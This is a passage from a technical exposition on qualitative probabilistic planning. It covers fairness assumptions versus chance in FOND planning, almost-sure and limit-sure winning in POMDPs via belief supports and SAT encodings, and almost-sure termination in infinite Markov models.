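Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin found the error in three papers: Patrizi, Lipovetzky and Geffner (2013), Camacho and McIlraith (2019), and De Giacomo and Rubin's own *Automata-Theoretic Foundations of FOND Planning for LTLf and LDLf Goals* (2018). In each paper the theorem is wrong for state-action fairness, as stated, but correct if the outcomes occur by chance. Aminof and colleagues also replaced a faulty proof in the 2018 paper. The proof assumed that a path visits each state at most once before it meets the goal, which is true of memoryless policies but not of the policies with memory that LTLf and LDLf goals may require.

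Their own algorithm redefines success so that a path succeeds if it is unfair or meets the goal. A path is unfair when some action is taken in some state infinitely often but one of its outcomes follows only finitely often. A condition that requires one thing to happen infinitely often and another only finitely often is called a Rabin condition, and known methods solve games in which the agent must satisfy at least one such condition from a list.

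For models described by variables, solving time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the goal, whether the environment is random, a fair opponent or an unrestricted one. In terms of the size of the model, the problem is EXPTIME-complete for chance and for an unrestricted opponent. For a fair opponent, Aminof and colleagues showed only that it is at least that hard and belongs to NEXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time by a machine that can guess. So replacing chance with a fair opponent is not known to reduce the computation needed, and it may make the problem harder.

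### Extreme fairness

The search for a rule that imitates chance is much older than these planning papers. In 1983, Amir Pnueli proposed extreme fairness for proving that random programs reach their goals. As van Glabbeek and Höfner present it, if the system is infinitely often in a state where some transition from a given set is possible, it must take a transition from that set infinitely often. The rule applies to every set, whether it contains one transition or many, that can be defined in a suitable logical language.

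Fairness has to be restricted to definable sets of transitions, because if arbitrary sets were allowed, some programs would have no fair paths. Suppose a program counts its steps and sets a bit to 0 or 1 at each one, so that it never returns to the same state. For any infinite path, take the set of all transitions not on it. A transition in this set is possible at every step, but the path never takes one, so the path is unfair. A language has only countably many formulas, so it defines only countably many sets, and with countably many sets every finite path can still be extended to a fair infinite one.

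In a finite system without choices, extreme fairness adds nothing to state-action fairness. If transitions from a finite set are possible infinitely often, then at least one of them is possible infinitely often, and state-action fairness already requires the path to take that one infinitely often. So a finite program reaches its goal on every extremely fair path exactly when it reaches it with probability one, as Pnueli claimed and van Glabbeek and Höfner confirm. The coin-tossing agent is not a counterexample, because a program's memory is part of its state. But the path $l, m, r, m$ repeated is also extremely fair, and it still fails the goal about $l$.

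According to Aminof and colleagues, researchers in program verification knew by 1983 that simple rules of this sort don't capture chance, and Pnueli and Zuck (1993) and Baier and Kwiatkowska (1998) used more elaborate ones. One way to strengthen the rule is to let it refer to the past. If the opponent must treat "$m$, just after $l$" as a separate situation, it cannot go to $r$ from there every time.

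No fairness rule can match chance for all goals at once. Each infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero, so the goal "any sequence but this one" has probability one. To match chance on that goal, the rule would have to exclude that sequence as unfair. The same argument applies to every sequence, so no fair path would remain. Almost-sure winning allows the ignored set of probability zero to depend on the goal and the policy, while a fairness rule fixes the set in advance.

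### Games with live edges

Banerjee and colleagues define a type of game based on the rule. The agent and an opponent move on a graph, and some of the opponent's edges are marked "live". If a play visits a vertex infinitely often, the opponent must use each live edge from that vertex infinitely often. If every outcome of every action is live, this requirement is state-action fairness.

Their smallest example is a loop like M1 controlled by an opponent, and the agent wins only if the edge to the goal is live. They point out that a live edge restricts the opponent less than a random choice would. When both edges from a vertex are live, the opponent may alternate between them in a fixed pattern, as in the coin model.

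Another of their examples has nine vertices, and the goal is to reach 6 or 9 without entering 1. In the ordinary game the agent wins only from 6, 8 and 9. With five live edges it wins from six vertices. Vertices 2 and 3 remain lost even though both have live edges that lead towards the goal. The opponent can go from 3 to 2 and from 2 to 1, visiting each only once, so the live edges have no effect. The outer loop of the almost-sure algorithm removes vertices like these.

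The framework also covers games with both chance and an opponent. In a stochastic game, the agent moves at some vertices, the opponent moves at others, and the rest are random. Banerjee and colleagues give the random vertices to the opponent and make all their edges live, which produces a game without probabilities. The agent can win this new game from exactly the vertices where it can win the stochastic game with probability one.

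This is consistent with the $l$-$m$-$r$ example because the goals in these games are Rabin conditions on the vertices of the graph, which depend only on the vertices that a play visits infinitely often. To handle a goal about order, one must first build the monitor into the graph, and the live edges then belong to the combined system. This is the construction that was unsound in the planning papers. It gives the right answer if fairness is a substitute for chance. If fairness is a literal assumption about the environment, stated in terms of the original states, the construction imposes a stronger assumption than the designer made.

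The reduction is also efficient. For a game with $n$ vertices and $k$ Rabin conditions, the algorithm of Banerjee and colleagues needs $O(n^{k+2}\,k!)$ set operations, regardless of the number of live edges. The best earlier method for stochastic games, which translated them into larger ordinary games, has a bound $(k+1)^{k+3}$ times greater, or 16 times for one condition and 4,096 times for three. On two case studies, their program was about ten times faster than a leading solver for stochastic games. A solver that treated the live edges as general fairness conditions did not finish.

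### Some actions fair, others adversarial

A planner may also need to treat some actions as random and others as adversarial. Suppose a guide at a junction sends the robot to one of two doors, and a push at either door leads into the room or back to the junction. The robot's only policy is to follow the guide and push. Rodriguez and colleagues analyse an abstract model with this structure under different assumptions about the two actions.

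| Who picks the door | Who decides whether the push works | Does the policy succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| chance | chance | yes |
| opponent | chance | yes |
| chance | opponent | no |
| opponent | opponent | no |

The general test combines the two conditions from the algorithms for worst-case and almost-sure winning. A policy succeeds if one can give every state it may lead to a number, with 0 for goal states, such that

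- if the policy takes a fair action in a state, at least one outcome has a lower number;
- if it takes an adversarial action, all outcomes have lower numbers.

If the pushes are fair, the doors can be numbered 1 and the junction 2, even if the guide is hostile. If an opponent controls the pushes, the junction must have a lower number than either door, because a push may lead back to the junction. But at least one door must also have a lower number than the junction, so no numbering works.

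With no fair actions, the plans that pass the test are the worst-case plans, and with only fair actions they are the strong cyclic plans. Rodriguez and colleagues also allow conditional fairness, in which an action is fair only on paths that use certain other actions finitely often. Their motivating example is a robot that clears a block by removing the blocks on top of it. Each removal lowers the pile by an unknown amount, so enough removals clear the block, provided the robot doesn't keep adding blocks to the pile. For the junction, conditional assumptions make no difference because any endless path uses both actions infinitely often, so the policy succeeds exactly when pushing is unconditionally fair.

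The designer still has to decide which actions to label as fair, and van Glabbeek and Höfner warn against assuming fairness too freely. In one of their examples, Bob keeps telephoning Alice, who can answer or do something else, such as eat an apple. Every fairness rule in their survey implies that she eventually answers, but in reality she may have broken up with Bob and never pick up. They object to the general belief that "if one tries something often enough, one will eventually succeed". They accept the assumption for a protocol that resends messages over an unreliable channel, because no such protocol could be proved correct without it. In the planner of Rodriguez and colleagues, a designer could mark the resending as fair and Alice's response as adversarial.

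## When the agent cannot see the state

A robot that always pushes needs to know only whether it is in the room yet. Other policies need information that the robot's sensors may not provide. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP whose agent sees only an observation of the state. It adds to an MDP a finite set of observations and a function that assigns one observation to each state. The agent cannot directly distinguish states with the same observation, so a policy must treat two histories in the same way if they contain the same sequence of actions and observations.

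Suppose the robot faces two doors that look identical. One is the jammed door, which opens with probability 0.2 on each push. The other is locked and never opens. The robot starts at either door with probability ½ and sees only whether it is in the room or at a door. It can push, or it can swap, which means driving to the other door.

### The belief support

The agent's belief is the probability of each state given its past actions and observations. The robot begins with probability ½ for each door. After one failed push, the probability that it is at the jammed door is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and after ten it is below 0.1. Even a small model can have infinitely many possible beliefs.

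The belief support is the set of states to which the belief gives a probability above zero. For the robot, this set is {jammed, locked} after any number of failed pushes. If the agent has support $B$, takes action $a$ and observes $z$, its new support is

$$B' = \{\, s' : s' \in \mathrm{supp}(s,a) \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } s' \text{ has observation } z \,\}.$$

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) point out in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* that this update uses only the graph of the POMDP, so an agent can carry it out without knowing the probabilities.

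Whether the agent can win almost surely depends only on the support of its belief. A policy's chance of success from a belief is a weighted average of its chances from the states in the support. Every weight is positive, so the average is 1 only if each of those chances is 1. A policy that wins almost surely from one belief therefore does so from every belief with the same support.

### Searching over sets of states

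The agent can always work out its support, so it can plan on a graph whose vertices are supports. An action leads from one support to a new support for each observation that might follow. The almost-sure algorithm for full observation also works with supports in place of states, except that it looks for a route to a target from every state in each candidate support. Each route uses only allowed actions, and the algorithm updates the support along the way. It removes any support that contains a state without such a route, and repeats until nothing changes.

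At each remaining support, the agent picks uniformly at random among the allowed actions. The state-support pairs then form a finite Markov chain in which every pair can reach a target, so the agent wins almost surely. As with full observation, the algorithm never removes a winning support.

At {jammed, locked} both actions are allowed. The robot needs to push if the door is jammed, and to swap and then push if it is locked. It therefore wins almost surely if it alternates between the two actions or tosses a coin at each step to choose between them. A deterministic policy that looks only at the support does not win almost surely, because it must either always push, which succeeds half the time, or always swap, which never succeeds.

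The search has to check every state in the support. Suppose the robot can no longer swap. The graph of supports then has an arrow from {jammed, locked} back to itself and another to {room}, as in M1. A search that ignores the individual states would report that the robot wins almost surely, although the robot fails whenever it starts at the locked door. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) gives an example with the same structure.

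*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) states that a belief wins exactly when its support wins in the graph of supports, but the robot without a swap is a counterexample. The claim also conflicts with the paper's lemma that every subset of a winning support wins, since {locked} does not win. The paper's main algorithm avoids the error because it requires a route from each state. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) includes this check explicitly and calls information about supports alone "inadequate".

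A second shortcut is to count a support as a goal only if all its members are targets. This is safe only if the agent recognises the goal on arrival. If the robot couldn't tell the room from the corridor, its support would always contain a door, so it would never count as a goal, even though "always push" would still win almost surely at the jammed door.

For worst-case plans, the graph of supports gives the right answer without the extra check, provided the agent recognises the goal. Any endless sequence of supports that misses the goal contains an endless path of states that also misses it, and one such path is enough to make a worst-case plan fail.

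### How large the search becomes

A POMDP with $n$ states has up to $2^n - 1$ non-empty supports. The states in a support must share an observation, which reduces the number, but 30 states with the same observation still have more than a billion subsets. One benchmark that Junges and colleagues use has 816 states and about $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ supports.

The 2009 paper proves that some problems require a policy of exponential size. Suppose the robot is on one of ten circular tracks, which have 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29 stops. All the stops look alike. The robot can move on to the next stop or try to leave, but trying to leave from anywhere except the last stop on its track wrecks it. It doesn't know which track it is on, so it has to keep moving until it would be at the last stop on every track. The tracks have only 129 stops in total, but this first happens after 6,469,693,230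 moves, the product of the ten track lengths. Any policy with fewer internal modes than that, randomised or not, fails with positive probability.

Deciding whether an almost-sure winning policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, even though the input lists every state. The proof again uses the alternating machine. A POMDP of modest size cannot store the machine's whole memory in its state, so it stores one randomly chosen cell, hidden from the agent. The agent must announce the contents of each cell as the computation reaches it. If it announces a wrong value, the cell might be the hidden one, so the agent fails with positive probability. The machine always stops, so the same proof shows that finding worst-case plans is also hard.

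Finding a policy that succeeds with probability above zero is easy by comparison. If the graph contains any route to the goal, an agent that chooses all its actions at random follows that route with positive probability.

For thresholds strictly between zero and one, the problem is undecidable: no algorithm can determine for every POMDP whether some policy reaches the goal with probability at least ½. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Tracol (2011), in *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words*, prove results of this kind by adapting an argument of Gimbert and Oualhadj. They consider an agent that observes nothing, so that a deterministic policy is just a sequence of actions. A finite model can store a text of any length as the digits of a probability, and each action can add more digits. The proof uses this to encode the Post correspondence problem, which gives a list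 of pairs of strings and asks whether some sequence of pairs spells the same text with its first strings as with its second strings. In simplified form, the agent's actions build both texts, stored as probabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and its chance of success is

$$\tfrac12\,\theta_1 + \tfrac12\,(1-\theta_2).$$

This equals ½ exactly when the texts match. Since no algorithm solves the Post correspondence problem, none can decide whether some sequence of actions succeeds with probability exactly ½. The argument extends to the other threshold questions. Almost-sure winning avoids this difficulty because it depends on supports, and a finite model has only finitely many of them.

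### Deterministic actions and an unknown start

The two standards agree in POMDPs where every action has a single outcome and the agent is uncertain only about which of finitely many states it starts in, each having positive probability. A deterministic policy then produces one path per starting state, because the state determines the observation, the observations so far determine the action, and the state and action determine the next state. If one of these paths misses the goal, the policy fails with at least the probability of that starting state. The policy therefore wins almost surely if and only if every path reaches the goal.

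Randomised policies can win almost surely without being worst-case plans, but they don't make more problems solvable. The agent could make all its random choices in advance, one for each history it might encounter, and then follow the resulting deterministic policy. The randomised policy's success probability is the average of the success probabilities of the deterministic policies that could result. If the average is 1, at least one of them wins almost surely, and that one is a worst-case plan.

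For example, if the jammed door is replaced with one that opens at the first push, the robot still doesn't know which door it is facing. But the plan "push, and if you are still outside, swap and push again" has two paths, and both lead into the room.

Much of contingent planning assumes this setting. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2014) assumes that actions are deterministic and observations are accurate, so each initial state gives a single execution path. In its running example, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid with two monsters. Each monster is in one of two squares, and the agent can smell it from an adjacent square. There are four possible initial states, so a plan has four paths.

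The SDR planner guesses an initial state, plans as if observations will match the guess, and replans when one does not. Because nothing is random, a mismatch proves the guess wrong and rules out at least that initial state. If actions had random outcomes, an unexpected observation could occur even if the guess were right.

*Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2023) and *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) define contingent planning in the same form, with deterministic actions and a formula that describes the possible initial states. The 2023 paper treats the stochastic version as a separate variant. Under these definitions, M1 is not a contingent planning problem, because its only action has two outcomes. So the contingent planning that Chatterjee and colleagues contrast with almost-sure winning is strong planning in the style of Cimatti and colleagues, which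 allows several outcomes per action.

Even if every movement is deterministic, a noisy sensor can again make a problem winnable almost surely but not in the worst case. Suppose the lift lets the robot out at one end of the corridor, but the robot doesn't know which. To avoid a pit, it must turn left at the east end and right at the west end. A lamp at the east end shows red half the time and is otherwise dark, and a lamp at the west end does the same with green. The robot wins almost surely if it looks until it sees a colour and then turns accordingly. No plan wins in the worst case, because the lamp might stay dark forever.

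### Searching for small policies with a SAT solver

Many practical problems have winning policies that need little memory. In a POMDP, a memoryless policy depends only on the current observation. Deciding whether a POMDP has a memoryless policy that wins almost surely is NP-complete, so a proposed policy is easy to check, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case. The problem remains NP-complete for policies with a fixed number of internal modes.

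Chatterjee and colleagues translate this search into a question for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. For memoryless policies, the formula has three kinds of variable:

- $A_{s,a}$ is true if the policy may play action $a$ in state $s$.
- $C_s$ is true if the policy may lead to state $s$.
- $P_{s,j}$ is true if the policy allows a route of at most $j$ steps from $s$ to the goal.

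The formula requires the policy to allow at least one action in each state and the same actions in states that look alike. It makes $C$ true for the starting state and for every possible outcome of an allowed action in a state where $C$ is true. For states other than the goal, it defines the routes step by step:

$$P_{s,j} \iff \text{for some } a,\; A_{s,a} \text{ and } P_{s',\,j-1} \text{ for some } s' \in \mathrm{supp}(s,a).$$

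Finally, every state with $C_s$ true must also have $P_{s,k}$ true, where $k$ is a chosen maximum length. This is the condition from the finite-model theorem, so the formula needs no variables for probability values.

For the two doors, the solver can allow both actions at both doors, with a route of length 1 from the jammed door and 2 from the locked one. If it allowed only pushing, the locked door would have no route.

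The requirement about states that look alike makes the problem hard. Without it, the formula describes an ordinary MDP, which graph search solves in polynomial time.

If the formula has a solution for some $k$, the policy it describes wins almost surely. If it has no solution for a given $k$, a policy with longer routes may still exist, unless $k$ is at least the number of states. To allow for memory, Chatterjee and colleagues add variables that describe how the policy changes mode, and track pairs of a state and a mode.

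They compared their method with an explicit solver that builds the graph of supports, allowing 30 minutes for each problem. In Hallway, a robot crosses a grid with traps, sees only the walls next to it, and may fail to move. In Escape, it evades an agent that wanders at random. In RockSample, a rover collects samples but breaks down if it samples a bad rock.

| Problem | States | Explicit solver | SAT solver | Modes needed |
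|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, smallest | 3,573 | 128.9 s | 0.6 s | 2 |
| Hallway, largest solved | 39,273 | over 30 min | 1,157.1 s | 2 |
| Escape, 9 × 9 grid | 6,564 | 688.6 s | 60.2 s | 5 |
| Escape, 12 × 12 grid | 20,739 | over 30 min | 505.1 s | 5 |
| RockSample, nine rocks | 25,173 | 197.3 s | 79.1 s | 2 |

The solver also showed that one mode is not enough for Hallway and that four are not enough for Escape. The times do not include generating the formula, and the experimenters chose suitable values of $k$ in advance.

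### Later solvers

Junges and colleagues removed the need to guess the number of modes and the length of the routes. Their solver first finds a memoryless policy that wins from some supports. It then adds a shortcut and searches again. The shortcut is an imaginary action that leads to the goal from the states where that policy wins and to a forbidden state from all others. In one small maze, three cells look alike, but the agent must go north from two of them and south from the third. No memoryless policy wins from the first two cells. The solver first finds a policy that wins from the cells to the north, then one that goes north and takes the shortcut. The combined policy has memory, because the agent must remember that it has switched policies.

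On the benchmark with 816 states and $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ supports, the new solver found a winning policy in 226 seconds. The 2015 encoding, with the best settings the researchers could find by hand, did not finish within 15 minutes, and neither did a direct search of the graph of supports. The new solver was slower on Evade, a game of avoiding a faster pursuer. With 8,108 states, it took 576 seconds, while the 2015 encoding with hand-picked settings took 270 seconds.

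The new solver can also produce a large collection of winning supports instead of a single policy. This collection can serve as a shield, which blocks every action that might lead outside it and lets a reinforcement learning agent choose among the rest. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) uses the same solver to restrict a planner that chooses actions as it runs. Carr and colleagues divide a large model into parts, compute a shield for each, and combine the shields. They report that this keeps agents safe in environments two orders of magnitude larger than other model-based methods can handle.

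Staying inside a shield doesn't guarantee that the agent reaches the goal. According to Junges and colleagues, the agent does reach it if it takes every allowed action infinitely often at each support that keeps recurring. This condition is too weak for policies with memory. A robot at the two doors that repeats "swap, push, swap" satisfies it, but if the robot starts at the jammed door, it only ever pushes the locked one. Choosing uniformly at random among the allowed actions avoids the problem.

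### Probabilities arbitrarily close to one

Limit-sure winning requires only that the agent can make its probability of success arbitrarily close to one. In a finite MDP with full observation, this is the same as almost-sure winning, because some policy attains the best possible probability. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* gives a small example with hidden states in which the agent can win limit-surely but not almost surely.

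In a version of the robot example, a latch holds the door shut and releases silently, with probability ½ each second. The robot can wait or drive, and it cannot tell whether the latch has released. If it drives into a latched door, it is wrecked. Waiting $n$ seconds and then driving succeeds with probability $1 - 1/2^n$, so the robot can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1, which is limit-sure winning. But no policy wins almost surely, because a policy that drives after $n$ seconds with probability $r > 0$ fails with probability at least $r/2^n$, and a policy that never drives never gets in.

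A robot doesn't need memory to succeed with probability close to one. If it drives with probability 0.01 each second and otherwise waits, it succeeds with probability about 0.98. If it drives with probability 0.001, it succeeds with probability about 0.998. But if the probability of driving is zero, the robot waits forever.

### When the exact numbers matter again

The latch example works for any release probability strictly between zero and one. In other POMDPs, limit-sure winning depends on the exact probabilities. Fijalkow, Gimbert and colleagues (2015), in *Deciding the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Leaktight Automata*, study agents that see nothing and choose a finite sequence of actions. Such a model is a probabilistic automaton, and the value 1 problem asks whether some sequences succeed with probability arbitrarily close to one. Their example has a parameter $x$ between zero and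 one:

| State | Action $a$ | Action $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| start | stay | left or right, with probability ½ each |
| left | stay with probability $x$, else back to start | goal |
| right | stay with probability $1-x$, else back to start | dead end |

The agent wants to play $b$ when it is on the left. It can play $b$ once and then $a$ many times. Most of the time this takes it back to the start, but if $x$ is above ½, an agent that has not gone back is more likely to be on the left. After $n$ plays of $a$, the odds in favour of the left are $(x/(1-x))^n$ to one. The agent repeats the round until it has almost certainly reached the goal or the dead end, and then its chance of success is close to

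$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-x}{x}\right)^n}.$$

With $x = 0.6$ and $n = 12$, this is about 0.992, and the agent needs about 900 rounds on average. If $x$ is ½ or less, no sequence succeeds with probability above ½. The supremum of the success probability therefore jumps from ½ to 1 as $x$ rises past ½, although the graph stays the same. For every $x$ strictly between 0 and 1, no sequence reaches the goal almost surely, because any sequence that might reach the goal might also reach the dead end.

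The guarantee can be useless in practice. For $x = 0.51$, a success probability of 99% requires $n = 115$, and the average number of rounds is then close to $10^{34}$.

Gimbert and Oualhadj proved in 2010 that no algorithm can solve the value 1 problem, disproving Bertoni's 1974 conjecture that one exists. *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* (Fijalkow, 2014) reports that the problem is complete for the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so even a program that could look up whether any other program halts could not solve it.

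Fijalkow and colleagues developed a partial method, the Markov monoid algorithm, which uses only the automaton's graph. Its yes answers are always correct, but it may miss automata that have value 1. It must miss the example above for $x = 0.6$, because the graph is the same as for $x = 0.4$, where the correct answer is no. They also define a class of automata, called leaktight, for which the algorithm is always right. Giving the agent more information also makes the problem easier. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) shows that for one class of POMDPs with this extra information, an exponential-time algorithm can compute the best probability of eventually observing a target state.

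Limiting the agent's memory also makes limit-sure winning decidable. The 2024 result is that the problem is NP-complete for any fixed number of modes.

| Probability required | Any policy | Fixed number of modes |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 1 | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| arbitrarily close to 1 | undecidable | NP-complete |
| at least a given number below 1 | undecidable | ETR-complete |

ETR-complete problems are as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers.

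In the NP-completeness proof, each action has a rank $k$, and the agent plays it with probability proportional to $\varepsilon^k$ for a small $\varepsilon > 0$. For the latch, waiting has rank 0 and driving has rank 1. Whether the chance of failure goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ shrinks depends on the powers of $\varepsilon$, not on their coefficients, so the exact transition probabilities again don't matter. In the example with left and right, a memoryless agent that very rarely plays $b$ succeeds with probability close to $x$. With more modes it can count further and succeed more often, but no fixed number of modes brings its success probability arbitrarily close to one.

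## Infinite models and changing probabilities

The proof for finite models relies on a limit on the number of steps to the goal and a positive lower bound on the probability of each step. A model with infinitely many states may lack one or the other. Whether the agent wins almost surely can then depend on the exact probabilities, even if the agent sees every state.

### The random walk

A counter starts at 1. At each step it rises by one with probability $p$ and falls by one with probability $1-p$, and it stops when it reaches 0, the goal. The possible paths are the same for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, and every state has a route to 0. In a finite model, such routes would guarantee reaching the goal with probability one. This model is infinite, and the counter stops almost surely only if $p \le \tfrac12$, as Esparza, Gaiser and Kiefer note in *Proving Termination of Probabilistic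 Programs Using Patterns*.

To see why, let $h$ be the chance of ever reaching 0 from 1. With probability $1-p$ the first step gets there. Otherwise the counter is at 2 and has to get back to 1 and then to 0. Getting from 2 to 1 is the same problem as getting from 1 to 0, shifted up by one, so each of the two stages succeeds with probability $h$:

$$h = (1-p) + p\,h^2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad (1-h)\,(1-p-p\,h) = 0.$$

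The solutions are $h = 1$ and $h = (1-p)/p$. If $p \le \tfrac12$, the second is at least 1, so $h$ must be 1. If $p > \tfrac12$, both are possible probabilities, and the smaller one is correct. To show this, let $r = (1-p)/p$, and let $h_n$ be the chance of getting from 1 to 0 within $n$ steps. Then $h_0 = 0$ and $h_{n+1} \le (1-p) + p\,h_n^2$, because a counter that gets from 2 to 0 within $n$ steps must get from 2 to 1 and then from 1 to 0, each within $n$ steps. If $h_n \le r$, then $h_{n+1} \le (1-p) + p\,r^2 = r$. So $h_n$ never exceeds $r$, and neither does its limit $h$.

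With $p = \tfrac23$, a counter that starts at $k$ reaches 0 with probability $1/2^k$. The block argument fails because the shortest route from $k$ to 0 has $k$ steps, so no single block length works for all states. In the fairness discussion, the memory of the agent that raised and lowered a counter followed this same walk.

The expected time $e$ from 1 to 0 satisfies $e = 1 + 2pe$, because with probability $p$ the walk moves up to 2 and then has two levels to descend, each taking $e$ steps on average. For $p < \tfrac12$ this gives $e = 1/(1-2p)$, which is 5 steps at $p = 0.4$ and 50 at $p = 0.49$. At $p = \tfrac12$ the equation becomes $e = 1 + e$, which has no finite solution, so the expected time is infinite. Half of these walks stop after one step, but about one in 1,250 lasts more than a million steps. In a finite model, by contrast, a finite-memory policy that wins almost surely reaches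 its goal in finite expected time.

Cutting the model down to a finite size changes the answer. Suppose the counter is capped at 30, so a rise from 30 leaves it there. By the finite-model theorem, it now reaches 0 with probability one, even at $p = \tfrac23$, but the average time is $3(2^{30}-1)$ steps, more than three billion. About half of the runs reach 0 quickly, and the others drift up to the cap and stay near it for a very long time. An engineer who truncates the walk and then runs a graph search will conclude that the counter reaches 0 with probability one, which is useless in practice and false of the original model.

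An unbiased random walk can also fail to reach its goal. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2024), in *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination*, recall the classical result for a walker on a grid who moves to each neighbouring point with equal probability. The walker reaches a given point almost surely in one and two dimensions but not in three or more. In three dimensions, every step has probability 1/6 and every point has a route to the goal, yet the walker may never reach it.

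### A door that gets stiffer

The goal can also be a single step away at all times and still be missed. Suppose the jammed door gets stiffer with every push, and push $n$ opens it with probability $1/(n+1)$. The chance that the first $N$ pushes all fail is

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{n+1}\right) = \frac12\cdot\frac23\cdots\frac{N}{N+1} = \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

This tends to zero, so the robot gets in with probability one, but the average number of pushes is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$, which is infinite. McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2018) analyse the same process as a program in *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination*.

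Now let push $n$ succeed with probability $1/(n+1)^2$ instead. Each factor splits into two fractions, and the products of both telescope:

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{(n+1)^2}\right) = \prod_{n=1}^{N}\frac{n}{n+1}\cdot\frac{n+2}{n+1} = \frac{1}{N+1}\cdot\frac{N+2}{2}.$$

This tends to ½, so the robot stays outside forever half the time. The possible paths are the same for both doors.

The sum of the success probabilities determines whether the robot opens a door almost surely. Let push $n$ succeed with probability $q_n < 1$. Since $1-q \le e^{-q}$, the chance that the first $N$ pushes all fail is at most $e^{-(q_1+\dots+q_N)}$, which tends to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the remaining probabilities add up to less than 1 from some push onwards. The chance that any of those pushes works is at most that remainder, so the robot fails forever with positive probability.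 The fading coin, with which the robot pushed with probability $1/2^n$ at its $n$-th opportunity, has a finite sum. If the robot pushed with probability $1/n$ instead, it would win almost surely, although its chance of pushing would still tend to zero.

### When the graph is enough after all

Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr (2007), in *Decisive Markov Chains*, call a chain decisive if, with probability one, it reaches either a target or a state with no route to a target. Every finite chain is decisive, and so are some infinite ones. A decisive chain reaches a target almost surely unless some path enters a state with no route to a target before visiting one, so whether it does depends only on its graph. The walk with $p = \tfrac23$ is not decisive, because every state has a route to 0 but half of the runs never reach it.

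A chain is decisive if there is a number $\alpha > 0$ such that, from every state, the chance of reaching a target is either zero or at least $\alpha$. The walk violates this condition, since its chance from $k$ is $1/2^k$, and so does the second stiff door, whose chance of opening after $N$ failed pushes is $1/(N+2)$. A chain is also decisive if, from every state, it almost surely returns to a fixed finite set of states. Protocols that send messages over unreliable channels have this property, because channels tend to lose more messages the more they hold, and so they keep emptying.

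Decisiveness matters for simulation too. A common way to estimate the probability of success is to simulate many runs, ending each one when it reaches a target or a state from which no target can be reached. Barbot, Bouyer and Haddad (2024), in *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains*, prove that these runs end almost surely exactly when the chain is decisive. For the walk with $p = \tfrac23$, each simulated run has probability $\tfrac12$ of never ending, and the steps of an unfinished run don't show whether it will end.

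Their remedy is to simulate a different chain that is decisive and to weight each run by its probability in the original chain divided by its probability in the new one. For the walk, swapping the two probabilities makes the counter rise with probability ⅓, so it reaches 0 with probability 1. Each rise doubles the weight and each fall halves it. A run from 1 to 0 has exactly one more fall than rises, so its weight is always ½, which is the probability of reaching 0 in the original walk.

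In infinite models with choices, limit-sure and almost-sure winning can differ even under full observation. *Qualitative Analysis of VASS-Induced MDPs* (Abdulla, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that control counters. In an example of the kind the paper uses, an agent collects as many tokens as it likes and then spends them one at a time on coin tosses, each of which reaches the goal with probability ½. With $n$ tokens it succeeds with probability $1 - 1/2^n$, which can be made arbitrarily close to one but never equal to one. The paper also proves that no algorithm decides worst-case, almost-sure or limit-sure reachability for all models with two counters.

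### Programs that stop with probability one

Most infinite models that engineers care about are programs, whose variables may take infinitely many values. A program terminates almost surely if it stops with probability one. If it leaves some choices open, it must stop with probability one however an opponent makes them.

Esparza and colleagues identify a large class of programs for which almost-sure termination still depends only on the graph. These programs are weakly finite, meaning that each starting state can reach only finitely many states, though there may be infinitely many starting states. One example is a random walk that stops at 0 or at $N$, where $N$ is an input. Each value of $N$ gives a finite model, so the finite-model theorem applies to every input, and the program terminates almost surely for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. A weakly finite program without open choices terminates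 almost surely exactly when every reachable state has a path to the end.

Checking that condition for all inputs at once is difficult, and ordinary termination checkers cannot do it directly because they check whether *every* run stops. Esparza and colleagues therefore choose a list of finite sequences of coin tosses and keep only the runs in which these sequences turn up one after another. Together, the discarded runs have probability zero, so the program terminates almost surely if all the remaining runs stop, which an ordinary checker can verify.

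One of their examples, taken from the FireWire protocol, tosses a coin until the result has changed 100 times. The search for a suitable sequence goes as follows:

1. Ask a model checker for a run that never stops. It finds the run with tails forever.
2. Require heads to keep turning up. The checker now finds the run with heads forever.
3. Require "tails, heads" to keep turning up. No endless run is left.

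For a finite program without open choices, one sequence is always enough. For the walk between 0 and $N$, no single sequence works for every $N$, but a list of two falls in a row, then three, then four, and so on does, because the run of falls eventually becomes long enough to bring the counter to 0 from anywhere below $N$.

This form of the method fails when the program contains open choices. Suppose that in each round an opponent picks heads or tails, the program then tosses a coin, and it stops if the two match. This program terminates almost surely. But if the list fixes the tosses in advance, an opponent who knows them can always pick the other side. Letting the required tosses depend on the opponent's picks fixes this.

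A family that contains a system of every size is infinite, though each system in it is finite. Lengál, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Termination for Parameterized Probabilistic Concurrent Systems (Technical Report)*, prove termination automatically for such families of distributed algorithms and biological population models. The usual fairness rule only forbids neglecting a process for ever, which is too weak for many of their examples because a hostile scheduler can make a process wait longer and longer. They therefore assume that the waiting time has some fixed bound, without assuming its value.

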